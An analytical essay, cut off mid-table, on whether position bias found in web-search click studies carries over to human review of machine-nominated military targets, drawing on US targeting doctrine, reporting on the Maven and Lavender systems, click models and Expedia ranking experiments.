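# Does position bias in clicks carry over to item-by-item approval decisions?

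## How does approving each item differ from picking one?

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list on what people do with it, apart from the item's quality. Most of the research on it concerns tasks such as web search, where a person looks at a page of ten results and clicks one. Someone who reviews military targets nominated by a machine has to approve or reject every nomination, so a reviewer who has approved the first of ten must still decide on the other nine.

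Web search is a choose-one task, in which a person picks one or a few items and may ignore the rest. Target review is, at least on paper, item-by-item approval, in which the reviewer must approve or reject every item. In both tasks, a ranker has put the list in order. The ranker may be a search engine or a staff officer who sorts targets by importance.

Click researchers have two main explanations for why clicks gather at the top. Limited attention means that people look at lower items less often or less closely. Ranker authority means that people take a high rank as evidence that an item is good; click researchers call its effect "trust bias". A click on the first result doesn't show whether the searcher never saw the sixth, or saw it and assumed it was ranked lower for good reason.

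In search, a result that nobody looks at gets no click, just like one that someone looks at and rejects. In an approval task, an item that gets no real scrutiny still gets a verdict, but one based on something other than its evidence. This default verdict may be approval, rejection or a hold. Scrutiny means examining an item's evidence closely enough for it to affect the verdict, so just opening a target's file does not count. Neglect lets bad items through if the default is approval and holds good ones back if the default is rejection. Ranker authority can affect verdicts without a default, because a reviewer who trusts the ranking already has a reason, good or bad, to approve items near the top.

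If each searcher clicks one of ten results, the shares of clicks at the ten ranks must add up to 100%, so a larger share for the first result leaves less for the others. Approval rates do not have to add up to a fixed total, because a reviewer can approve all ten items or none. The approval rate could be 95% at every rank. A steep fall in clicks from the first rank to the tenth therefore does not show, on its own, how steeply approvals would fall.

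### Sensitivity and criterion

A careful reviewer with a good list and a careless reviewer with any list can both have a high approval rate. To tell them apart, we need to know which items deserved approval. An item is valid if the evidence supports approving it, and invalid otherwise. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and judgement, describes the reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells valid items from invalid ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before approving an item.

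Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of valid items and 10% of invalid ones. Then

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area is to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.90) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(0.10) is −1.28.

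Subtracting gives the distance between the centres of two bell curves. Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of some strength, and the reviewer approves any item whose impression exceeds a fixed threshold. The impressions from invalid items form one bell curve, and those from valid items form another of the same width further to the right. In the example, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the valid curve and 1.28 above the centre of the invalid one, so the distance between the centres, d′, is 2.56 standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes both approval rates but not d′.

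The usual measure of the criterion is c = −½ × [z(approval rate of valid items) + z(approval rate of invalid items)]. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the curves and negative when the reviewer leans towards approving. Three invented reviewers show how the measures can diverge. The last column gives the approval gap, which is the approval rate of valid items minus that of invalid items at the same rank.

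| Reviewer | Valid items approved | Invalid items approved | d′ | Criterion c | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 80 points |
| Lenient | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.37 | 77 points |
| Not looking | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 0 points |

The lenient reviewer tells good items from bad as well as the balanced one but needs less evidence to approve an item. The reviewer who is not looking approves as many valid items as the balanced one, so counting only approved valid items would not distinguish the two. The approval gap is easier to read than d′, but it can shrink a little when only the criterion changes, as it does between the first two rows. Because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, d′ can't be calculated for a reviewer who approves everything until the analyst applies a small correction.

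### Target review in US joint doctrine

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff have published their rules for target review in some detail. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out doctrine for targeting by forces from more than one service, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives the procedure step by step. Both describe how review should run, which is weaker evidence than a record of how a headquarters ran it.

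A command, service or agency first nominates an entity, which may be a facility, person, organisation or piece of equipment. Analysts build an electronic folder of evidence on it. Staff who did not prepare the nomination check it against a set standard and send it back with reasons if it falls short. If the nomination passes, the entity becomes a candidate target.

Intelligence agencies then vet each candidate, judging whether it matches its description in the folder. The standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 instruction, they receive about 20 candidates in a session and normally have ten working days to answer, or 48 hours when the request is urgent. They consider nine elements of each candidate, including its location, its function and the sourcing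 of the intelligence. Each agency then votes on each candidate, choosing to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain.

The instruction also forbids the joint force from logging an agency's missing vote as an abstention. The joint force must record that no response arrived and brief that fact to the commander or to whoever holds the authority to validate targets. This keeps an agency's failure to respond from counting as a verdict, but neglect by an analyst inside the agency can still produce one. A nonconcur vote needs a written rationale, and an abstention needs a statement that the agency lacks the intelligence or the expertise to judge. A plain concur needs neither. If a hurried analyst has a default verdict, it is probably "concur", because that vote takes the least work.

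In their 2016 document, the Joint Chiefs allowed commanders to skip vetting but advised against it because skipping it could significantly increase operational risk. But in their 2018 document, they called vetting optional and reserved it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would strain the agencies.

Validation is the operational and legal check. After a legal adviser makes a recommendation, a commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, decides whether the candidate meets the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Only then does the candidate officially become a target. In the doctrine, "validated" means that somebody with authority has approved the target, whether or not the evidence supported the approval. A validated target can therefore fail to be "valid"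 as defined above, and review exists to prevent that error.

Commands then choose from the validated targets, and a board or working group combines their choices into one prioritized draft list, which the joint force commander approves. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 publication, the draft may contain more targets than the available forces can engage, and in that case planners draw a "cut line" below the targets that they will most likely reach. The line is an estimate and doesn't guarantee whether any target will be struck. Still, a low rank reduces a target's chance of being struck even if every reviewer judged it without bias. A study of position bias in target review would therefore have to measure the reviewers' verdicts, not which targets were struck.

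The publication also warns that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective, because the targets may work only in combination. The ten verdicts may therefore not be separate, and a commander might keep a doubtful item because other targets depend on it. This would look like leniency in the figures, but it would not be caused by attention or trust.

In this procedure, the agencies vote and the validating officer makes a first decision before the board ranks the targets by priority. The 2016 instruction provides for a further validation, for engagement, when targets go onto the prioritised list, so some judgements on single items may take place with the ranking in view. But for the most part, the people who judge items one by one do not have the official ranking, and the commander who has it approves a list. A batch of 20 candidates still has some order, and a reviewer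 may read an unintended meaning into it. A machine that nominates and ranks in one step would show the first reviewer a deliberate ranking.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military targeting. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Officials have said less than reporters about its use in the 2026 war with Iran. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, discussed the difference with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. By her account, US Central Command has announced that it struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. She says it has also confirmed using a variety of AI tools, which sometimes cut work from hours or days to seconds, but has not named Maven. Manson herself reports that the system is Maven and that it includes Anthropic's language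 model Claude.

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson compared the interface to Google Earth, describing a map with white dots that each carry information such as elevation, coordinates and whether the dot is friend or foe. She said the AI helps to search the data, offers ways of identifying and selecting targets, and pairs them with weapons. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, Maven also helped to "generate and prioritize targets" in the war. Prioritizing matters more than generating for position bias. A map doesn't put its dots in ranked order, so rank can sway a reviewer only if the screen also shows the priorities, for example as a numbered list or a score beside each dot.

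The same article divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is right, but the result is the pace of the whole campaign. Many officers can work at once, and under US doctrine planners develop most targets before the day of the strike, so 86 seconds is a poor estimate of how long anyone spent on a given target.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little visibility into why the machine had flagged them. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. Both can be true, because an "accept" early in the process is not an order to strike.

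The anecdote is suggestive but has several possible explanations. The targeter may have stopped looking because his attention was limited. He may have come to trust the machine, as his change of heart suggests. Or the targets may have been good, in which case he was right to keep accepting them. He may also have had nothing to scrutinise. If the screen did not show the grounds for a nomination, paying more attention would not have raised his sensitivity. If he did trust the machine, he trusted whatever it nominated, and a reviewer who trusts every nomination equally has no position bias, however much he defers.

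GZERO Media also reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures measure the machine's output, not how many targets people approved. Reviewing each of 5,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts, every day.

### Lavender

The best-known reports of machine-nominated targets concern Israel's war in Gaza, and the military disputes their central claim. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI program called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists, with no requirement to examine the raw intelligence behind them.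 One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers also said the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024), which relayed the investigation without verifying the unnamed sources, mentions a score from 1 to 100 for each person. Such scores could be used to sort a queue, but that doesn't mean officers reviewed the names in that order.

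If the account is accurate, officers approved names by default, and their 20-second check could catch a woman the program had marked by mistake but not a man with no tie to any armed group. The reported error rate also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for sensitivity. With one name in ten wrong, an officer who approved every name would be right nine times out of ten without distinguishing the correct names from the wrong ones.

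Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports testimony the Guardian gathered, which includes a parallel to each explanation of position bias. One officer said he added nothing as a human beyond a "stamp of approval", and that this saved a lot of time. Another trusted the machine more than a grieving soldier because it "did it coldly". The sources also said that before pressure for more targets grew after 7 October 2023, several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off. This testimony is about deferring to a machine's nominations in general, and doesn't show that officers deferred more to names near the top of a list.

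In its published response to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the system in question is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each identified target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target.

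The military and the officers contradict each other about what the program does. Their disagreement about how review works may partly arise because the military cites its directives while the officers describe their habits. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts "at least partially consonant" and emphasises what happens after the machine's first pass. It argues that such a tool could serve as a specialised search engine if there were enough analysts to examine every recommendation. A reviewer using it that way would be a searcher again, free to ignore most of the list, but neither the officers nor the military describe the job that way.

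### Formats of approval

"Approving targets" covers several tasks. In vetting, each agency votes on every candidate in a batch of about 20. In dynamic targeting, the US doctrinal term for dealing with targets that turn up during operations, candidates can arrive one at a time and under time pressure. Manson's targeter clicked a button for each target, and his screen may have shown them one at a time or as a list. The commander approves the whole prioritised list at the end of the American process. The format is loosest in the Lavender testimony, where one of +972's sources, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), described copying targets by the hundred from the system's lists.

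An item's rank can influence a reviewer in some of these formats and hardly at all in others. A list with a button beside each item is most like a page of search results, because the reviewer can see the order and skim the lower part. When items arrive one at a time, rank becomes a place in a sequence, and the ranker's authority can influence the reviewer only if they know or guess that the best items come first. When the reviewer signs off on a whole list at once, there are no approval rates by rank to compare, so a position effect could show only in which items the reviewer strikes out or moves.

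The testimony about Maven and Lavender describes the pace and manner of review, but a test for position bias needs the share of items approved at each rank, separately for valid and invalid items. The American procedure should produce some of the necessary data, since the 2016 instruction requires staff to record vetting votes and validation results in a military database. Anyone with access to those records would also need the order in which each reviewer saw the candidates, and a later, independent finding on which candidates had matched the description in their folders.

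## Why do people click the first result?

Search engines log which items appeared at which rank and what people did with them, which is much of the data a study of target review would need. The logs do not show where people looked, so researchers have also tracked searchers' eye movements in a laboratory.

### Eye-tracking experiments

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 undergraduates at Cornell University to answer ten questions using Google. For five questions the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and for the other five they had to find a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. An eye tracker recorded each fixation, a pause of about 200 to 300 milliseconds in which the eye rests on one spot. A result counted as viewed if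 at least one fixation landed on its summary (the title, snippet and address). The tracker gave usable data for 29 students.

The students viewed the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first much more. Viewing fell faster from the third result down. Results below the sixth got much less attention because only the first five or six fitted on the screen. Once a student started scrolling, rank had less effect on viewing.

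Students who viewed the results equally but clicked them unequally may have trusted Google's ranking, or they may have ignored rank and picked the more promising summary. Google usually puts the better result first, so either would lead to the same pattern of clicks.

The researchers therefore ran a second phase with 22 students. Software intercepted Google's results and showed some students the original order, some the top two results swapped, and the rest the whole list reversed. No student suspected this when asked afterwards. The tracker gave usable data for six students in the normal condition and five in each of the others. Five judges who had not done the searches then ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked. When two judges both had a preference between the same two summaries, they agreed 82.5% of the time.

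The same team published a longer analysis in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). These are its counts for pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges rated one above the other:

| Order shown | More relevant result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
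| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The more relevant result got a larger share of these clicks when it was listed first. If the students had chosen by relevance alone, its share would have been the same in either position. In the normal order, it got 19 of 20 clicks when it was first and 2 of 7 when it was second. In the swapped order, it got 15 of 16 and 7 of 17. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.003).

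Google's first result could often have been better in some way that the students noticed and the judges missed. That would explain why, in the normal order, students clicked a first result that the judges rated lower. The swapped order tests this explanation by putting Google's first result second. In that order, when the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked the first more often, by 10 to 7.

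The sample is small, with 199 results pages from fewer than 22 students across the two conditions. The significance test also treats every page as independent, although one student who habitually clicked the top result could have contributed many of them.

Reversing the whole list moved the mean rank of clicked results from 2.66 to 4.03. In a list of ten, the mean would have risen to 8.34 (11 − 2.66) if students had clicked the same results wherever they appeared, and stayed at 2.66 if they had clicked the same positions whatever appeared there. The actual shift was about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34. This is only a rough gauge, since the groups contained different students who typed their own queries. Students in the reversed condition also looked further down the page and clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

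In 2005 the researchers concluded that users have "substantial trust" in the search engine, but in 2007 they concluded only that position substantially influences clicks, and called trust a conjecture. The weaker claim is better, because the finding that students viewed the top two results equally covers their whole visit to the page, including anything they viewed after clicking. Before clicking the first result, students in the first phase had viewed the second only 56.8% of the time. The tracker missed some looks, since it recorded a look at the first result before only 90.6% of the clicks on it. If it missed looks at the second result at the same rate, the true figure would be about 63%.

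So in more than a third of their clicks on the first result, the students had probably not yet seen the second. They may have trusted Google, or they may have found the first summary good enough and stopped reading. Stopping early is a form of limited attention and requires no belief about the ranker. An approval task formally prevents it by requiring a decision on every item, though a reviewer can still stop reading closely.

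Other studies give stronger evidence that people trust the search engine's ranking. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) varied where the right result appeared. People looking for information tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant, which the paper attributes to high confidence in the search engine. When people were looking for a particular page, the summaries made the right result more obvious. This suggests that rank matters more when the evidence on the screen is inconclusive. The economists Glick et al. studied click rates and concluded that rank partly controls which results get people's scarce attention, but mainly lets the search engine's reputation stand in for that of individual websites.

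### A replication ten years later

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, interpreted the same kind of experiment as strong evidence of trust. College students strongly favoured higher links even when the summaries were less relevant. Students given a worse ranking examined it more closely, but not enough to make up for it fully. Five of the six authors also worked on the 2007 analysis described above, and the three conditions are the same, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

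Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment at a German university in 2016. The researchers collected complete data from 25 students, mostly in library and information management or related subjects. The students worked from prepared results pages and could not type their own queries. After each of ten tasks, they rated the relevance of every summary and page from 0 to 100, whereas Pan and colleagues had used outside judges.

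In the normal order, the top result received about 80% of first clicks, and nobody chose any of the last five. In the swapped order, the same result was second and still received about 55%. In the reversed order, it was last and received about half of the students' first clicks. Students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one. But some of them also clicked results in the top five that no student had chosen when those results were in the bottom five.

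The researchers measured the effects of position and relevance with the F statistic, which compares the variation associated with a factor to the unexplained variation. For the number of fixations on a summary, F was 7.5 for position and 3.6 for relevance. For clicks, F was 8.3 for position and 33.7 for relevance. All four effects were statistically significant. So position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had a much stronger influence on what they clicked.

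This looks more like limited attention than deference to Google, but it doesn't rule out trust. Position still affected clicks, and the analysis doesn't show whether that was because searchers looked less at lower results or because they believed less in them. The ratings may also exaggerate how much relevance mattered. The searchers rated the results themselves, which Schultheiß and colleagues count as an advantage, but they did so after visiting the pages they clicked, when they knew which ones had the answer. A student might well give a higher rating to a summary that had just led them to the answer. The researchers also acknowledge that people who study how search works may be less inclined than others to defer to it.

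### The position-based model

Click models put looking and choosing into a formula. The simplest in wide use, the position-based model, gives the probability of a click as

P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant) = θₖ × γ.

Here k is the rank, θₖ (theta) is the probability that a searcher examines the result at that rank, and γ (gamma) is the probability that the result is relevant to the query. The searcher clicks a result if and only if they examine it and it is relevant. Examination depends only on rank, and relevance does not depend on rank. If everyone examines the first result and one searcher in five examines the fifth, then θ₁ = 1 and θ₅ = 0.2. A result with γ = 0.5 then gets a click 50% of the time at rank 1 and 10% of the time at rank 5.

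Engineers can estimate θ by shuffling results at random for some users. After shuffling, the results at every rank are equally good on average, so any difference in click rates must come from rank. If shuffled results received clicks 30% of the time at rank 1 and 6% at rank 5, θ₅ would be a fifth of θ₁.

Shuffling the results measures the whole effect of rank, and in this model all of it goes into θ, the examination probability. But θ would also fall with rank if searchers looked at every result and distrusted the low-ranked ones, so a low θ doesn't prove that people failed to look.

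### Adding trust to the model

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, gave trust its own terms. They distinguished the actual relevance of a result from its perceived relevance, which is what the searcher concludes after examining it. Two new probabilities connect them:

- εₖ⁺ (epsilon plus) is the probability that a searcher who examines a relevant result at rank k judges it relevant.
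- εₖ⁻ (epsilon minus) is the probability that a searcher who examines an irrelevant result at rank k mistakenly judges it relevant.

The probability of a click is then θₖ × εₖ⁺ for a relevant result and θₖ × εₖ⁻ for an irrelevant one. For a result that is relevant with probability γ, the two combine:

P(click) = θₖ × [εₖ⁺ × γ + εₖ⁻ × (1 − γ)].

If εₖ⁺ is 1 and εₖ⁻ is 0 at every rank, searchers make no mistakes and the formula reduces to the position-based model. Under trust bias, the two error terms change with rank. Most obviously, εₖ⁻ is higher near the top.

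Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, chose values for these terms in order to simulate clicks. They took examination to be inversely proportional to rank, a common choice in such simulations, and approximated the error terms from the results of Agarwal and colleagues. In their setting with high trust, the values at ranks 1 and 5 are as follows:

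| | Rank 1 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, θₖ | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Relevant result judged relevant, εₖ⁺ | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant result judged relevant, εₖ⁻ | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Click on a relevant result, θₖ × εₖ⁺ | 0.98 | 0.188 |
| Click on an irrelevant result, θₖ × εₖ⁻ | 0.65 | 0.026 |

A relevant result is about five times as likely to get a click at rank 1 as at rank 5, almost entirely because people are more likely to examine it there. An irrelevant result is 25 times as likely, because examination and trust each contribute a factor of five. With these numbers, trust mainly increases clicks on irrelevant results near the top.

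The two causes also call for different corrections. Limited attention scales down the clicks at each rank, so an analyst can correct for it by giving more weight to clicks at neglected ranks. Trust adds clicks that don't reflect relevance, which the analyst has to subtract. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that reweighting alone cannot, in general, correct for trust bias. Suppose a result at rank 1 has a click rate of 0.815. Subtracting 0.65, the click rate of an irrelevant result at that rank, leaves 0.165. Dividing that by 0.33, the difference between the click rates of relevant and irrelevant results at that rank, gives a probability of relevance of 0.5. The 0.33 difference is the click equivalent of the approval gap.

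### How well the trust model fits

Agarwal and colleagues compared the two models on search logs from Gmail and Google Drive. They fitted both to one week of searches from May 2018 and scored them on a second week by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the searcher did with each result. The scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Service | Position-based model | Model with trust | Improvement |
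|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | −0.364 | −0.351 | 3.6% |
| Google Drive | −0.343 | −0.332 | 3.2% |
| Gmail, expert users | −0.356 | −0.339 | 4.8% |

The gains are consistent and statistically significant, but modest. They are not just the result of having more adjustable parameters, because the second week's data played no part in the fitting. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to what happened in Gmail rose from about 69.5% to 70.4%. Giving each of the roughly six results on a Gmail list a one-in-six chance of a click would score about −0.45. The position-based model improved on that by 0.087, and the trust terms added another 0.013.

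The fitted values matched trust bias in only one direction. Searchers' mistakes were mostly clicks on irrelevant results near the top. The model also allowed for searchers underrating good results low on the list, but εₖ⁺ was close to its maximum at every rank, so there was little sign of this. Adding trust to the model raised the estimates of how often people examined lower results, so the simpler model had probably counted some results that people saw but distrusted as results they hadn't looked at.

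A live test in Gmail was less decisive. Agarwal and colleagues trained ranking systems on clicks corrected in different ways and ran each system on about 100 million queries. Compared with a system that used corrections from shuffled results, the system based on the trust model raised the share of queries with a click by 0.33% (±0.28%), and the one based on the position-based model raised it by 0.26% (±0.40%). Only the trust model's gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are too close to show that one model is better than the other.

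The better fit could also have other explanations. Nobody judged whether each email or file was relevant, which would have been hard with private messages. The researchers instead estimated relevance from the clicks and from features that the search system had recorded for each result. If these estimates missed some of what made a high-ranked email useful, clicks on it would look like misplaced trust.

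The choice of data may also exaggerate trust. In these services the list of results disappears after one click, and the researchers discarded every search that ended without a click. That removed the people who looked through the list and rejected all of it, which makes clicks on irrelevant results look more common than they were.

### What a click count cannot show

The trust model's formula shows why no number of clicks can settle whether searchers overlooked a result or saw it and rejected it. The model has three parameters at each rank, θₖ, εₖ⁺ and εₖ⁻, but as Vardasbi and colleagues point out, only the products θₖ × εₖ⁺ and θₖ × εₖ⁻ are needed to calculate click probabilities. Clicks can determine these two products, which isn't enough to work out all three parameters.

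At rank 5 in the example, the products are 0.188 and 0.026. One explanation is that searchers are inattentive: only 20% look at the fifth result, and 94% of those who see a relevant one there recognise it. Another is that 94% look but distrust results low on the list, so only 20% of those who see a relevant result accept it, along with about 2.8% of those who see an irrelevant one. Both explanations give the same products and predict the same clicks. Clicks alone therefore cannot rule out a lower εₖ⁺ paired with more examination, which weakens the finding that εₖ⁺ stays near its top value at every rank.

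The ratio of the two products is more reliable because θₖ cancels out. At rank 1 an irrelevant result is 66% as likely to get a click as a relevant one (0.65 ÷ 0.98), and at rank 5 it is 14% as likely (0.026 ÷ 0.188). If the estimates of relevance are sound, clicks near the top distinguish relevant results from irrelevant ones less well than clicks lower down. Looking at low results less often wouldn't explain this difference, because it would reduce clicks on relevant and irrelevant results by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

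The order in which people read partly solves the problem. Searchers mostly work down the page, so if someone clicks the third result and not the second, they probably saw the second and passed over it. Joachims and colleagues tested this rule against their judges' preferences. In the first phase, the judges preferred the clicked result in 80.8% of the pairs where they had a preference, compared with 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. But the students had viewed the second result before only 82.6% of their clicks on the third, and the first result before only 73.9%. The rule also leaves out everything below the last click, which searchers are most likely to overlook.

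Eye tracking helps establish what people saw, but a fixation can be very brief. Schultheiß and colleagues counted any pause of at least 50 milliseconds, which is much too short to examine a result closely. Researchers who want to separate the two causes have to change either how much effort it takes to look or how much people trust the ranking, while holding the other constant. Some experiments with online shoppers come closer to this than click logs can.

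The label "trust bias model" can also mislead, because a good fit for the whole model does not measure trust. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) points out that the model covers three effects that researchers used to treat separately: the fall in examination with rank, the extra clicks on irrelevant results near the top, and the absence of clicks on results that the system never displays.

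The position-based model was still a standard starting point in 2026. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) call it "foundational" and note that many methods for learning from clicks depend on it. They say only a few works assume trust bias or a cascade, in which searchers read down the list and earlier results affect whether they reach later ones.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis worry that existing click models give a single best estimate for each quantity, even though many combinations of examination and relevance can explain the same clicks equally well, so their model gives a range of plausible values. They present the range as a useful approximation, because in theory their fitting method could shrink it to a single point. Because the model has no separate term for trust, the range covers uncertainty about θ as a whole and does not divide θ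 into looking and trusting.

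## How much of the effect is effort and how much is belief in the ranking?

Economists who study online shopping also want to know why people favour the top of a list, because the answer affects how far a website can steer customers by reordering its products. They ask whether rank changes the effort of searching or the reward people expect. The effort includes scrolling to a lower item, noticing it and opening it, and roughly corresponds to limited attention. The expected reward depends on whether people believe that items near the top are better. This belief corresponds to ranker authority, although it can come from experience with a list as well as from trust in whoever ordered it.

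### Why effort and belief look alike

Much of this research builds on a model of search that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. A shopper can see some things about each product right away, such as its price, but has to spend effort opening the product to learn the rest. Each unopened product has a reservation value, which is how good the shopper's best find so far would have to be for opening that product to stop being worth the effort. The shopper opens the product with the highest reservation value first, stops when the best find beats the reservation value of everything still unopened, and takes the best find.

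Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, write the reservation value as

z = a + μ + σ × ζ(c ÷ σ).

Here a is the value the shopper can already see, μ (mu) is the average hidden value the shopper expects at that rank, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the hidden values, and c is the effort of opening the product. The function ζ (zeta) decreases as c increases.

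Suppose the visible part of a product is worth 20 points, the hidden part averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 12, and opening the product takes 1 point of effort. Then ζ(1/12) is 1.00, and the reservation value is 20 + 40 + 12 × 1.00 = 72 points. If a product further down takes 2 points of effort to open, ζ(2/12) is about 0.61 and the reservation value falls to 67.3. It would fall by the same amount if the effort stayed at 1 point but the shopper expected hidden values at that rank to average 35.3 points instead of 40. Both changes make the shopper skip the product equally often, so we can't tell them apart from a record of what people opened.

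If the ranker started putting the worst products first, people who start at the top of the list to save effort would keep doing so, but those who start there because they expect better products would gradually learn to start elsewhere.

### Hotels in random order

In 2013 the travel website Expedia released records of hotel searches for a machine-learning contest. It had put the hotels in random order for about a third of the searches. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used these records to measure the effect of rank separately from the quality of the hotels. It found that rank affected which hotels people clicked, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had clicked on it.

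*The Power of Ranking* (Ursu, 2015), an early draft, describes the data in more detail. The data cover 317,218 searches, each showing an average of 25 hotels. Clicks fell with rank in a similar curve whether the order was random or Expedia's own. In Expedia's order, clicks on higher-ranked hotels were more likely to lead to a booking, presumably because Expedia ranked better hotels higher. In the random order, the share of clicks that led to a booking was the same at every rank.

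This result is closer to item-by-item approval than any result in the click studies. Clicking on a hotel is like opening a target's folder, and booking is like approving the target. If the comparison holds, people judge an item on its merits once they have opened it, however low it was on the list.

However, people who click on a low-ranked hotel are a selected group, because something about it, such as its price or star rating, attracted them despite its position. Suppose half of a hotel's customers are keen and book after 20% of their clicks, and the other half are lukewarm and book after 10%. At rank 1, both halves click equally often, so 15% of clicks lead to a booking. At rank 20, only the keen half clicks, so the figure should rise to 20%. If it is still 15%, the low rank must have put off some of the keen customers after they clicked. A constant booking rate could therefore mean either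 that rank has no effect after a click or that selection hides its effect.

Expedia's sample also included only searches with at least one click, and it over-represented searches that ended in a booking. In the contest data, 90% of searches in Expedia's order ended in a booking, compared with 10% of those in random order. In a separate set of hotel searches in Manhattan, only 3% of searches with a click ended in a booking. Over-representing bookings raises the booking rate at every rank, but it shouldn't flatten a trend across ranks. A bigger limitation is that the random searches produced only about 10,000 bookings, spread over about 30 ranks, so a small effect of rank could be hard to see.

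Some later work starts from Ursu's result. Compiani and three co-authors (2023) also use Expedia data, but they assume that rankings affect what people search and not how much they value what they find, so a good fit would not be independent evidence for that assumption.

### The opaque offers

Ursu also used the opaque offers on Expedia's pages to study why rank changed clicks. These offers are discounted deals that reveal the hotel's name only after the customer has booked. Most pages included them, usually in the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd places. The fifth hotel on the list was therefore in sixth place on pages where an offer had pushed it down, and in fifth place on others.

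An opaque offer moves a hotel further down the page but doesn't change how many hotels Expedia ranks above it. If people judge a hotel only by its rank among the hotels, this shouldn't affect its clicks, but if effort matters, the hotel should lose some. From the opaque offers and other patterns in the data, Ursu concluded that a high rank makes a hotel easier to search but doesn't change what people expect of it.

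The argument works only if people ignore the offers when they judge a hotel's rank. Many people may only vaguely believe that the good hotels are near the top of the page. They would expect less of a hotel that an offer had pushed down, so they would click on it less, just as they would if it had become harder to reach. An offer is also a cheap alternative, so it could draw clicks away from nearby hotels. And the 13% of searches with ordinary hotels in those four positions may have been for different kinds of destinations.

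Ursu expressed the effect of rank as the price increase that would deter as many people as moving a hotel down one place. The size of the effect is much less well established than its direction, since her estimate went from 53 cents in the 2015 draft to $2.64 in her dissertation (Ursu 2016) and $1.92 in the published paper.

### Telling people that the order is random

Expedia did not tell customers when it had shuffled the hotels. Fong and colleagues argue that this leaves belief in the ranking intact, because people who think they are seeing Expedia's "Recommended" order still have a reason to start at the top. They designed an experiment in which some participants knew the order was random.

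Their first study had 961 participants in the United States, who each completed ten shopping tasks. In each task they had to choose one product from a list of ten. A product was worth the sum of two bonuses. Bonus A, which averaged 20 points, was visible from the start. Bonus B, which averaged 40 points and varied much more, appeared only when the participant opened the product, which cost 1 point. The two bonuses were unrelated, and the researchers told participants so. Participants received $1 for every 400 points.

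The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

| Group | Order of the products | What participants knew about it | Effect of moving down one rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Roughly from highest to lowest Bonus B | Nothing | 0.55 points |
| Undisclosed random | Random | Nothing | 0.3 points |
| Disclosed random | Random | That it was random | 0.3 points |

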